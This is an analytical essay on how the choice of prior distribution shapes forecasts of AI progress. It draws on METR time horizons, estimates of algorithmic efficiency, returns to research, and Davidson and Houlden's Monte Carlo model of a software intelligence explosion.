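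A flat prior over doubling times needs an upper bound, even with data this good. Such a prior is proportional to 1/g² in the growth rate g, which is infinite at zero growth. A bell curve around the estimate always gives zero growth some density, so without a bound the total probability would be infinite. In METR's case the choice of bound makes no practical difference, because the estimate is more than nine standard errors from zero. A maximum doubling time of ten years gives the same answer as one of a billion years.

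The trend is more precise than the measurements behind it. A week before the update, METR (2026) warned readers to take its error bars seriously. The time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, then one of the most capable models, was about 289 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from 109 to 1,225 minutes. With the larger task set, the estimate became 320 minutes, and the upper limit was 2.3 times the estimate. An error of that size is 1.2 doublings, while the horizon grew by about 6.5 doublings between the first version of GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, from 3.5 to 320 minutes. Even a large error in one horizon therefore has a moderate effect on the slope, which also depends on the other models.

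The interval for the trend comes from resampling METR's tasks and the models' attempts at them, so it doesn't cover every source of error. The previous task set gave a doubling time of 165 days for the same period. METR suspects that the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and notes that people had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks estimated to take eight hours or more. The doubling time also depends on the starting date. METR got 89 days for models since 2024, with no interval, and 196 days for the whole period since 2019. These choices change the doubling time by far more than the choice of prior, which changes it by 2 percent.

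Comparing the two task sets also shows that the same change can look larger or smaller depending on whether it is expressed as a doubling time or a growth rate. METR wrote that progress was 20 percent more rapid under the new tasks. The doubling time fell by about 20 percent, from 165 to 131 days, but the growth rate rose by 26 percent.

### Hardware, and why growth rates add

The price of computing has a steadier record. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites Epoch's estimate that the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year, which is 0.38 doublings per year, or a doubling time of 2.6 years. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites a finding by Hobbhahn and colleagues that the price-performance of chips used for machine learning doubled about every two years. Hobbhahn's group also found that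 specialisation, such as hardware support for less precise numbers, had contributed up to another factor of ten.

For doubling times between 2 and 2.6 years, the choice of prior hardly matters. The mean growth rate is 0.43 doublings per year if the prior is flat over the doubling time and 0.44 if it is flat over the growth rate.

Even much greater uncertainty about the hardware trend would have little effect on the growth of effective compute, because the components' growth rates add and hardware's is the smaller. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that between 2012 and 2019 better algorithms cut the computation needed to train an image classifier to a fixed accuracy by a factor of 44. Hardware improving at the pace of Moore's law would have gained a factor of 11 over the same period. Together these make a factor of 484, or about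 9 doublings in seven years, with 5.5 from algorithms and 3.5 from hardware.

Suppose that algorithms improve threefold a year, or 1.58 doublings, and that the hardware doubling time is between 1.5 and 6 years. The mean hardware growth rate is 0.31 doublings per year with a flat prior over doubling times and 0.42 with a flat prior over growth rates, a difference of 35 percent. Adding algorithms brings the totals to 1.89 and 2.00, which differ by only 6 percent. Now suppose that hardware is known to improve 1.3-fold a year and that the doubling time for algorithms is between 4 and 16 months. The longest doubling time is again four times the shortest, so the two priors again give mean growth rates that differ by 35 percent, this time for algorithms. But the totals are now 1.77 and 2.25 doublings per year, a difference of 28 percent. A forecaster with limited time should therefore examine the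 prior for algorithmic progress first.

Sometimes the total is also easier to measure than its parts. In Ho and colleagues' 2024 model, algorithmic progress has the same effect as making a language model larger or giving it more training data. The growth rates of this "effective" size and "effective" data add up to the growth rate of effective compute. Neither of these two rates is distinguishable from zero. When the researchers refitted the model to resampled data, fits with faster progress in one tended to have slower or even negative progress in the other, but the sum was positive in about 95 percent of fits.

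The paper's rounded central estimates imply doubling times of roughly 12 years for effective size and 9 months for effective data, for a combined doubling time of a little under 9 months. A flat prior over each of these doubling times would need an upper bound, which the data don't provide, and would exclude the negative growth rates that appear in many of the fits. A single prior over the combined growth rate avoids both problems.

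### Algorithmic efficiency

Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate has been the standard reference for algorithmic efficiency. They collected more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, all on the same few collections of text, and fitted the model of size and data described above. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Their summary rounds this to about 8 months, with a range of around 5 to 14.

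A forecaster who used only the rounded range would get quite different probabilities from the three priors. The chance of a doubling time under 7 months is 22 percent if the prior is flat over doubling times, 33 percent if it is log-uniform and 44 percent if it is flat over growth rates.

This ignores some of the evidence, because the data support values near 8 months better than values near either end of the published interval. If the forecaster instead represents the evidence as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on 8.4 months and as wide as that interval, and combines it with each prior, the chances of a doubling time under 7 months become 18, 27 and 37 percent. Both sets of figures are illustrative. The prior therefore still matters here despite more than a decade of data, whereas less than three years of data made it irrelevant for METR's time horizons.

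The 8-month figure also depends on the method. When Ho and colleagues pooled their ten best-fitting models, the median was 7.8 months, but the interval widened to 1.5 to 17.6 months. They also used a more direct method, tracking how much computation later models needed to match a well-known language model. This gave a doubling time of 14.9 months with Megatron-LM as the reference, 5.9 with GPT-2 and 6.9 with Gopher.

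*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) reports an even larger effect for image classifiers. The computation needed halved every 7.7 months for 60 percent accuracy and every 0.67 months for 88 percent accuracy. If the second rate lasted a year, the computation needed would fall by a factor of about 250,000.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that the 8-month trend is largely an artefact of growing scale rather than a steady stream of new ideas. Transformers replaced an older design, the LSTM, around 2018, and their advantage over it grows with the size of the training run. If developers had adopted transformers and then only built bigger ones, Ho and colleagues' method would still have recorded algorithmic progress every year. The essay puts other improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 at less than tenfold, or about 30 percent a year, not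 counting better training data and methods for handling long texts. Its author admits to having no experience of training language models and draws heavily on another paper for this part of the argument. But if the argument is right, the 8-month trend is a poor guide to how fast efficiency would grow if training runs stopped getting bigger.

Two research groups published new estimates in late 2025. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured the cost of running models rather than training them. They collected prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and fitted a line to the logarithm of the cost of completing a benchmark, holding the score constant. The cost fell 5- to 10-fold a year for the best-value models. To isolate the effect of algorithms, they used only models that anyone can download and run, since competition keeps their prices close to the cost of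 the hardware. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices and found an algorithmic improvement of about threefold a year.

Dividing by the hardware factor subtracts its growth rate, so a small error in the hardware trend changes the estimate only slightly. An error of 0.1 doublings per year would change the threefold estimate to 2.8 or 3.2. The estimate depends much more on the level of performance. On a test of graduate-level science questions, before adjusting for hardware, the cost of reaching scores in the lowest band fell 1.7-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the highest band fell 31-fold.

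*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates the growth of algorithmic efficiency in training. It combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. Separating the effect of better algorithms from that of more computation requires knowing how much capability rises when developers use more computation and change nothing else. Only three families of models, all versions of Meta's LLaMA, had enough data to measure this sensitivity. Dividing the yearly gain in capability at fixed computation by it gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. The central estimate was about sixfold a year, with a range from 1 to 50.

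Most of this uncertainty comes from the sensitivity. The first two LLaMA families imply efficiency gains of about 5- and 4-fold a year, but LLaMA 3.1 implies 20-fold. The researchers suspect that the LLaMA 3.1 figure is less reliable but have no strong reason to exclude it. The same paper estimates the growth of overall capability quite precisely, at 0.55 units per year (95 percent interval 0.45 to 0.67). A forecaster who extrapolates overall capability can therefore use a measurement with a relative error of about 10 percent, while one whose model needs algorithms as a separate input has a range from 1 to 50.

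The highest figures come from a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) analysis of "catch-up" progress, which is how much less training computation later models need to match an earlier model's score. The median across performance levels was a 16-fold reduction a year and the weighted mean was 60-fold, both calculated on a logarithmic scale. Leaving out two influential models lowered the mean to 44-fold but did not change the median.

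Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind and a co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, thought the method was unreliable because the results for individual levels ranged from 1.15-fold to more than 19,000-fold a year. He also suspected that newer models are better tuned to the benchmarks. He still agreed that threefold is too low for catch-up progress. After taking other considerations into account, the analyst estimated 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200.

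| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly factor | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Training image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7 | 16 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Training language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7 (1.8 to 6.3) | 8.4 months (4.5 to 14.3) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running models, 2024–2025 | 3 | 7.6 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Training, combined benchmarks | 6 (1 to 50) | 4.6 months (2.1 to no limit) |
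| MIRI | Training, catch-up progress | 16 to 60 | 2 to 3 months |

(Each source gives either a yearly factor or a doubling time, and the other column is a conversion.) The estimates differ partly because the researchers measured different things. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate is useful for predicting how much it will cost to run today's models next year, but modelling how efficiently the leading companies will train their next models requires a different estimate. Choosing the relevant quantity narrows the range, but the estimate of 1- to 50-fold is still very wide even though it covers a single quantity.

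### The yearly factor as a third scale

A yearly factor of 1 means no growth, so the doubling time is infinite and no uniform prior over doubling times can cover the range from 1 to 50. The forecaster could start the range slightly above 1, but her forecast would then depend on the exact starting point. The table gives the median yearly factor for four priors, with the upper end fixed at 50.

| Lowest yearly factor | T flat | T log-uniform | g flat | Yearly factor flat |
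|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 8.7 | 25.8 |
| 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 7.4 | 25.6 |
| 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.2 | 7.1 | 25.5 |
| 1 | No such prior | No such prior | 7.1 | 25.5 |

With a flat prior over doubling times, reducing the lowest annual growth factor from 1.1 to 1.01 allows doubling times of up to 70 years, and median growth falls to almost zero. A log-uniform prior over doubling times has a milder version of the same problem. A flat prior over growth rates can include zero growth without this problem.

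The last column uses a prior that is flat over the yearly factor. Since that factor is 2^g, the implied density over growth rates is proportional to 2^g, so it doubles with each extra doubling per year. Half of the probability then lies above 25.5-fold a year, and the chance that the true figure is below Ho and colleagues' central estimate of six is only 10 percent, compared with 46 percent under a flat prior over growth rates. Someone who reads "1 to 50 times a year" and samples uniformly from that range is therefore making a strong assumption of fast progress, probably unintentionally.

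The term "log-uniform" can also be ambiguous. The logarithm of the yearly factor is proportional to the growth rate, so a log-uniform prior over yearly factors is the same as a flat prior over growth rates. A log-uniform prior over doubling times is different, so two modellers could both describe their priors as log-uniform, over equivalent ranges, and still have different priors.

The four priors give closer results when the range excludes very slow growth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2- to 6-fold a year for algorithmic efficiency, or doubling times from 12 down to 4.6 months. All four priors can be used over this range. The chance of more than a threefold gain per year is 40 percent if the prior is flat over doubling times, 52 percent if it is log-uniform over them, 63 percent if flat over growth rates, and 75 percent if flat over yearly factors.

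Averages also depend on the scale used. The three LLaMA families gave yearly factors of 5, 4 and 20, which average 9.7. Averaging the growth rates instead gives a yearly factor of 7.4, and averaging the doubling times gives 6.0. The difference would be much greater for the results behind MIRI's estimate, because a single value of 19,000 would dominate an average of yearly factors. MIRI's analyst took the mean on a logarithmic scale, which is equivalent to averaging growth rates.

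The analyst's overall estimate of 20-fold a year, with an interval from 2 to 200, is also symmetric in doublings per year, where the interval runs from 1 to 7.6 and the estimate is 4.3. METR's interval for time horizons is instead roughly symmetric in the logarithm of the growth rate. Published intervals can therefore suggest a suitable scale, but not always the same one.

Uncertainty about algorithmic efficiency strongly affects some forecasts. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) used a Monte Carlo model to test whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed amount of hardware and a fixed number of human researchers. Progress kept accelerating in 49 percent of runs. It never did so in the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress, but it did in 85 percent of the fastest fifth. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the rate of efficiency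 progress would resolve 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all the other inputs would resolve 24 percent. He notes that existing estimates of the rate differ by a factor of ten. If a modeller replaced his distribution with a uniform one over a range that wide, drawing doubling times would produce more runs with slow progress, and fewer with fast progress, than drawing yearly growth factors.

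## Returns to research and whether progress accelerates

Researchers also use the growth rate of software efficiency to estimate returns to research (r), the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research input. They usually divide this rate by the growth rate of research input. The pace of progress depends on 1/r.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, asked whether AI progress would keep accelerating if AI did all AI research on a fixed amount of hardware. Better AI can do more research, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. They compared the growth of software efficiency in several fields with the growth in the number of researchers. Efficiency had probably grown faster, which implies that r, the ratio of the two growth rates, is above 1. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a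 software intelligence explosion be?*, built a Monte Carlo model to estimate how fast progress would become and how long it would keep accelerating.

### The rule for successive doublings

The model starts when AI takes over all AI research. Hardware stays constant from then on and only software improves. Davidson and Houlden say that software has doubled when an improvement is as useful as being able to run twice as many copies of the AI on the same hardware. Let S be the level of software, L the research labour that AI supplies, C the computing power available for experiments, and R the research input that labour and computing produce together. Leaving out constants, the equations are

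dS/dt = R^λ × S^(1 − β)

R = L^α × C^(1 − α)

L = S.

The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent α is the importance of labour relative to computing power, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as software gets better.

Since C is constant, substituting the second and third equations into the first makes dS/dt proportional to S^(λα + 1 − β). Dividing by S gives a software growth rate proportional to S^(p − β), where p = λα. Here p measures the returns to parallel labour, because doubling labour at a given moment multiplies the pace of progress by 2^p. Davidson and Houlden's central value for p is 0.3, so doubling labour makes progress 23 percent faster.

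When software doubles, its growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(p − β) and its doubling time by a factor of 2^(β − p). Davidson and Houlden define r as p/β. Replacing β with p/r gives the model's central rule:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1)).

Each doubling of software takes 2^β times as much effective research as the one before, but the improved AI does 2^p times as much per month. If r is above 1, p is larger than β, so each doubling is quicker than the last. If r is exactly 1, each doubling takes the same amount of time, and if r is below 1, each takes longer than the last.

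Researchers can also use the definition r = p/β to estimate r from history. When people do the research, and ignoring changes in computing power, the growth rate of software is proportional to L^p / S^β. If software has grown at a steady rate, L^p and S^β must have grown at the same rate, so p times the growth rate of labour equals β times the growth rate of software. Therefore r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of labour.

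The rule contains 1/r because the time to the next doubling depends on how much research that doubling requires. Suppose research input doubles every 10 months, which is close to Tadepalli's estimate for staff at leading AI companies. Software then doubles every 25 months if r = 0.4 and every 2.8 months if r = 3.6. Because software's growth rate is proportional to r and its doubling time to 1/r, choosing between flat priors over r and 1/r is the same problem as choosing between flat priors over growth rates and doubling times.

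If r stayed constant above 1, doubling times would shrink so fast that software would become infinitely good in a finite time, about 29 times the length of the first doubling at r = 1.2 and p = 0.3. Davidson and Houlden avoid this by giving software a ceiling and lowering r by the same amount with each doubling, until it reaches zero at the ceiling. Progress therefore accelerates only while r is above 1. If r starts at 1.2, it falls to 1 after a sixth of the doublings between the starting point and the ceiling, and progress slows after that.

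### How Davidson and Houlden arrive at 1.2

They start with Epoch's analysis of computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling in the number of researchers. They then make five adjustments.

| Reason for the adjustment | Change | Resulting r |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate from computer vision | | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AI | × 2 | 2.8 |
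| Developers also improve models after the main training run | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| The scale of hardware stops growing | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse before AI takes over research | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The largest upward adjustment converts training efficiency into the forecasting model's measure of software. When training efficiency doubles, developers can train an AI model with twice as much effective compute. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that this is worth about 1.7 doublings in the number of copies, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Davidson and Houlden choose 2. The next adjustment covers techniques such as fine-tuning, better prompts and software that lets a model use tools.

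They reduce r from 4 to 3 because researchers' computing power for experiments has grown over time, and in the model that growth stops. They keep this reduction small because the most important experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs, and the number of such experiments a company can afford has not grown much. They then reduce r again because some past progress may have come from finding methods that work only on larger hardware. OpenAI's study of image classifiers, which held performance fixed, found a doubling time of 16 months where Epoch had found 9, so they multiply r by 9/16.

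For the last adjustment, they assume that software is now about ten orders of magnitude below its ceiling and that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches that ceiling. Each order of magnitude of progress then lowers r by 0.17. They expect about three orders of magnitude by 2030, which lowers r by about 0.5.

The upward adjustments multiply r by 2.9 and the downward ones by about 0.3, so they nearly cancel, but r is sensitive to each adjustment. Illustrative arithmetic on Davidson and Houlden's steps puts r at about 0.6 without the adjustment for more capable AI, and at about 2.1 without the adjustment for the scale of hardware. They also estimate r from improvements in running efficiency alone, which avoids having to put a value on better capabilities, and get a range of about 1 to 2.

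The estimate of 1.2 is uncertain, so the model draws this value from a log-uniform distribution between 0.4 and 3.6, a factor of three in each direction. It also draws p from a log-uniform distribution, between 0.15 and 0.6.

One reason to prefer a logarithmic scale here, separate from the argument about reciprocals, is that all five adjustments amount to multiplying r by some factor (about 0.7 for the last). A 20 percent error in any factor therefore changes the estimate of r by 20 percent. Several independent errors would produce a distribution closer to lognormal than log-uniform. A lognormal with a median of 1.2 and 95 percent of its probability between 0.4 and 3.6 gives a 63 percent chance that r is above 1, compared with 58 percent for the log-uniform.

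### Other estimates of r

Epoch researchers Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r separately for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers to measure research input. Their central estimates were above 1 in all three fields, but only language models had a 90 percent interval entirely above 1.

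They have little confidence in these figures. Counting papers on language models misses ideas that came from elsewhere, such as the residual connections in transformers, which draw heavily on work in computer vision. If research outside the AI companies has grown more slowly than research inside them, including it would lower the estimated growth of inputs and raise the estimate of r. Economists developed the underlying model for economies whose inputs grow by a few percent a year, but AI could multiply research labour many times over within a few years.

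Ho and Whitfill also measured research input by OpenAI's spending on computing and its number of staff. They give computing a weight of about two thirds, based on its share of research spending. Their growth rates imply an r of about 0.96 if labour and computing grow together. If only labour grows, as in Davidson and Houlden's scenario, their weights reduce r to about a third of its value, which puts all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates below 1.

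Davidson and Houlden make a much smaller reduction for the same problem, from 4 to 3. If they had divided by three at that step and kept the other steps the same, their central estimate would have been about 0.5. The assumption about how heavily AI research depends on computing power can therefore matter as much as the choice of prior.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) used Ho and Whitfill's estimates to calculate how quickly progress could accelerate. Averaging over the three fields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4. Each doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the one before, and progress becomes ten times faster within about a year and a half. Under Davidson and Houlden's rule, with the same r and p = 0.3, each doubling takes 94 percent as long as the one before, so progress would need about 40 doublings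 to become ten times faster, compared with 8.5 in Chan and colleagues' calculation.

The difference comes from p. Chan and colleagues leave out the need for computing power, so their p equals λ, which is 1.40. A value above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, which should less than double if researchers duplicate each other's work. This may be a sign that the data provide little information about λ and β separately. Whether progress accelerates depends only on r, but how strongly it accelerates also depends on p.

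Chan and colleagues list reasons why r could be higher or lower than these estimates. Some past software gains may have depended on the rapid growth in computing power at the time, which would make the estimates too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run. They also measure how efficiently models are trained, although the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently models run.

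Tadepalli's estimate relies mainly on running efficiency. He divides efficiency growth of 1.33 doublings per year by research staff growth of 1.24 to get r = 1.07 (95 percent interval 0.45 to 2.52). In his Monte Carlo model, r is above 1 in 56 percent of runs. For acceleration to last, he also requires that AI take over the remaining human research tasks fast enough. Davidson and Houlden do not need this condition, because they start from full automation.

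His figure for efficiency growth is an average of four estimates, and it depends heavily on whether one averages growth rates or doubling times.

| Estimate | Weight | Doublings per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of running language models | 1/2 | 1.69 | 7 months |
| Training language models | 1/6 | 1.43 | 8 months |
| Training image classifiers | 1/6 | 1.33 | 9 months |
| Training improvements that do not depend on scale | 1/6 | 0.13 | 92 months |

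Tadepalli averages the growth rates and gets r = 1.07. Averaging the doubling times with the same weights gives about 22 months, which lowers r to 0.44. A weighted average on a logarithmic scale gives r = 0.83. The last two values are illustrative calculations from his inputs, not results he published. The slowest estimate has little influence on the average growth rate but accounts for most of the average doubling time. Whether the central estimate of r is above or below 1 therefore depends on the choice of scale.

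### The chance that r is above 1

Davidson and Houlden's bounds on r of 0.4 and 3.6 correspond to values of 1/r from 2.5 down to 0.28. The table compares their log-uniform distribution with flat distributions over r and over 1/r. The last row gives the average of p(1 − 1/r), the number of times the pace of progress doubles when software doubles, so a positive number means acceleration. These are illustrative calculations using their bounds, with p fixed at 0.3, not results they published.

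| r between 0.4 and 3.6 | r flat | Log-uniform | 1/r flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median r | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.72 |
| Chance that r is above 1 | 81% | 58% | 33% |
| Mean change in pace per doubling | +0.09 | about 0 | −0.12 |

The chance that progress accelerates is 81 percent if the prior is flat over r and 33 percent if it is flat over 1/r. The gap is this wide because the upper bound on r is nine times the lower one. If Davidson and Houlden had set their bounds at half and twice the central estimate, the chance would have been 78 percent with a prior flat over r, 63 percent with one flat over log r, and 47 percent with one flat over 1/r.

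With the log-uniform distribution, acceleration is more likely than not, but the average change in pace is approximately zero because slowdowns can be larger than accelerations. However high r is, 1 − 1/r stays below 1, so the pace always doubles less than 0.3 times per doubling of software. Slowdowns have no such limit. At the upper bound of r, 3.6, the pace doubles 0.22 times and the next software doubling takes 14 percent less time. At the lower bound, 0.4, the pace halves 0.45 times and the next software doubling takes 37 percent more time.

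The average change is +0.13 in the 58 percent of cases where r is above 1, and −0.19 in the other 42 percent. Multiplying each average by its probability gives about +0.08 and −0.08, which cancel, so the overall average is zero. The probability that progress will accelerate is the 58 percent. The average poorly describes a typical case, since the median change is +0.05.

It is easy to lose track of the distribution, as Davidson and Houlden's description of a typical acceleration shows. They use r = 2.5, which they say is close to their median among cases where r is above 1, and conclude that the pace of progress doubles about once every five doublings of software. But the median of those cases under their log-uniform distribution is about 1.9, which would mean the pace doubles about once every seven doublings. The 2.5 they use is closer to the 2.3 that a uniform distribution over r would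 give.

For a version of the model that starts before full automation, they leave out the last adjustment and use a range for r of 0.57 to 5.1, centred on 1.7. The probability that r is above 1 is 90 percent with a uniform prior on r, 74 percent with a log-uniform prior and 51 percent with a uniform prior on 1/r. The priors still disagree, but all three make acceleration more likely than a slowdown.

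The table repeats this comparison for other published ranges and shows when the prior matters most. It includes the estimates already described and one for computer chess, which Tadepalli lists with a central value of 0.83.

| Range of r | r flat | Log-uniform | 1/r flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli, 0.45 to 2.52 | 73% | 54% | 33% |
| Ho and Whitfill, reinforcement learning, 0.38 to 2.71 | 73% | 51% | 28% |
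| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision, 0.73 to 2.09 | 80% | 70% | 58% |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models, 1.07 to 3.21 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Computer chess, 0.53 to 1.12 | 20% | 15% | 11% |

These figures are calculated with the ends of each interval as hard limits, so they exaggerate the certainty of the language-model row. The prior matters most when the range is wide and 1 is near its middle. For computer chess, nearly all of the range is below 1, and acceleration is unlikely under all three priors. Tadepalli's estimate is newer than Davidson and Houlden's, but its range is nearly as wide and its centre is closer to 1, so it does little to settle whether progress accelerates.

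### Sampling r or the exponents behind it

Davidson and Houlden discuss an objection to how their program draws parameters. It draws r and p independently, but the growth equation contains p and β, and r is only the ratio of the two. For a given r, a high draw of p therefore implies a high β. The objection is that it might be better to draw p and β, which determine how the model behaves, and calculate r from them.

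They reply that their best evidence is about r, because researchers can observe how fast software and research inputs have grown. Suppose this evidence shows that r is 2. If p is high, β must be high too, or the ratio would no longer match the evidence. They accept that a more sophisticated method is possible, but they describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and do not expect such a method to change the result much. They think uncertainty about the right parameter values matters far more than the sampling procedure.

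Tadepalli's analysis supports the first part of this reply. The level of technology has no natural unit, so in his model historical growth rates determine the ratio of the exponents but not each exponent separately. However, the same growth rates are equally good evidence about 1/r, the growth of research input divided by the growth of software. Davidson and Houlden's reply therefore justifies estimating the ratio, but it does not determine the shape of the ratio's distribution.

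Drawing r and p independently also ignores that both scale with the importance of labour, α. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, an α of one half gives Davidson and Houlden's central values of p = 0.3 and r = 1.2. Lowering α to one third gives p = 0.2 and r = 0.8, so progress slows instead of accelerating. If α is a major source of the uncertainty, high values of r should tend to come with high values of p. Accelerations would then be stronger, and slowdowns milder, than independent draws suggest.

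Sampling β instead of r can change the chance that progress accelerates. If p stays at 0.3, then since β = p/r, the range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r corresponds to a range of 0.083 to 0.75 for β, and progress accelerates when β is below 0.3. If β is log-uniform over this range, so is r, and the chance of acceleration is still 58 percent. If β is uniform, so is 1/r, and the chance falls to 33 percent.

Letting p vary over its own log-uniform range makes little difference to this comparison. With β drawn independently of p from the same range as before, the chance of acceleration is 58 percent if β is log-uniform and 36 percent if it is flat. In the log-uniform case, the spread of outcomes is also close to that of the original procedure, with a standard deviation of 0.23 for the change in pace per doubling, compared with 0.22. (All of these figures are illustrative arithmetic on Davidson and Houlden's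 ranges.)

Davidson and Houlden are therefore right that it hardly matters whether they sample r or β, provided the distribution is log-uniform. A modeller who switched to β and also gave it a flat distribution would get a much lower chance of acceleration. Davidson and Houlden do not propose a flat distribution over β, and their evidence gives no particular reason to use one, so the 33 percent figure shows how sensitive the result is to the choice of distribution and is not a rival estimate.

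The fall from 58 to 33 percent also doesn't refute their expectation about the main result, the number of years of progress that fit into one year. That number also depends on the initial speed-up when AI takes over research and on the distance to the ceiling. If progress starts at eight times its recent pace, which is their central assumption, one year can bring several years' worth of progress even if r is somewhat below 1.

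## From input distributions to the probability of fast takeoff

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, 57 percent of the Monte Carlo runs produce at least three years of AI progress in one year, and 18 percent produce at least ten. A year of progress means the amount that software and computing power together have recently produced in a year, although in the model all of it has to come from software. Davidson and Houlden ask readers to take at most one significant figure seriously.

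These probabilities depend on the initial speed-up (f), how many times faster software progress becomes when AI first takes over AI research. Its distribution is log-uniform, but a forecaster could instead have chosen a uniform distribution over f or over the doubling time that f implies.

### The initial speed-up

Davidson and Houlden draw f, the speed-up from automation, from between 2 and 32, with a median of 8. They assume that software recently doubled every 3 months, so the first doubling after automation takes between about 3 and 46 days. A flat prior over f has a median of 17, which gives a first doubling in about 5 days. A flat prior over the doubling time has a median of 24 days, which corresponds to a speed-up of 3.8.

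The 3-month figure is adjusted from Epoch's estimate that training efficiency doubles every 8 or 9 months. The paper shortens this to 6 months to include improvements made after the main training run, then halves it to count the capability gains that also doubled its estimate of r.

To estimate the speed-up, they imagine AI that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. They then collect several estimates of how much faster software would improve.

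| Method | Speed-up of software progress |
|---|---|
| Asking five AI researchers for the total effect | 10 |
| Asking them about each source of speed-up separately | 28 |
| Asking researchers how much less computing power would slow them down | 21 |
| Analysis behind the scenario *AI 2027*, for AI that matches the best coders | 5 |
| The economic model used in the simulation | 15 |

The researchers' direct answers ranged from 2 to 20 for progress as a whole, with a geometric mean of 5. Davidson and Houlden double the mean to 10 because they attribute only half of recent progress to software. In the economic model, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times faster, and having each of them think 30 times faster makes it 5.5 times faster. The second effect is larger because faster researchers do not duplicate each other's work.

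Four of the five estimates are above 8. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median because weaker AI systems would probably have found the easiest improvements already. This judgment changes the central estimate more than the averaging method does. The mean of the five speed-ups is about 16, while averaging the matching doubling times gives a speed-up of about 11.

### A version with constant pace

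A simplified model isolates the effect of the prior on f. Suppose r is exactly 1 and software has no ceiling, so progress continues at whatever pace it has after automation. Software accounts for half of recent progress, so three years of total progress requires six years' worth of software progress. Fitting that into one year requires a speed-up of at least 6, and fitting ten years of total progress into one year requires at least 20.

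Under a flat prior on f, the chance of a speed-up of at least 6 is (32 − 6)/(32 − 2), or 87 percent. Under a log-uniform prior, it is log(32/6)/log(32/2), or 60 percent. A prior that is flat over the doubling time is also flat over 1/f, so the chance is (1/6 − 1/32)/(1/2 − 1/32), or 29 percent. The table repeats the calculation for the other published results. Its three columns for the priors are illustrative calculations, not results from the paper.

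| Progress | f needed at constant pace | Doubling time flat | Log-uniform | f flat | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years in 1 year | 6 | 29% | 60% | 87% | 57% |
| 10 years in 1 year | 20 | 4% | 17% | 40% | 18% |
| 3 years in 4 months | 18 | 5% | 21% | 47% | 41% |
| 10 years in 4 months | 60 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 12% |

The choice of prior changes the probability of three years of progress in one year by a factor of three, and the probability of ten years of progress in one year by a factor of ten. The effect is larger for ten years because that requires a speed-up closer to the top of the range, where the priors differ most in relative terms.

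The log-uniform figures in the first two rows are very close to the published ones, but this does not validate the simplified model. That model omits both the acceleration or slowdown that r produces and the ceiling on software, and these omissions happen to offset each other over one year but not over four months. For the shorter period, it gives half the published chance of three years of progress. It gives no chance of ten years, because constant progress at the maximum speed-up of 32 yields only 5.3 years' worth in four months, whereas some runs in the full model accelerate well beyond their initial pace.

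### Limits on the effect in the full model

The published figures also show that the full model is less sensitive to the prior on f than the simplified one. Davidson and Houlden point out that doubling f makes the whole process twice as fast. So for any values of the other inputs, producing three years of progress within a year requires a minimum speed-up, and producing it within four months requires three times that speed-up.

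If progress continues at a constant pace, the minimum speed-up needed for a fast takeoff is always 6, and tripling it to 18 reduces the chance under the log-uniform prior from 60 to 21 percent. In the full model, tripling the minimum reduces the chance only from 57 to 41 percent. Many runs must therefore have the same outcome at almost any speed-up between 2 and 32, because the other inputs make progress either accelerate strongly or stall.

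These two figures let us put a limit on how far the result could move. Suppose that 41 percent of the combinations of other inputs produce three years of progress in four months at any speed-up in the range, and that the other 59 percent need a speed-up of about 15 to produce that much progress in a year. If f is log-uniform, it is above 15 in 27 percent of draws, which gives the published 57 percent. If f is uniform, it is above 15 in 56 percent of draws, which gives 74 percent.

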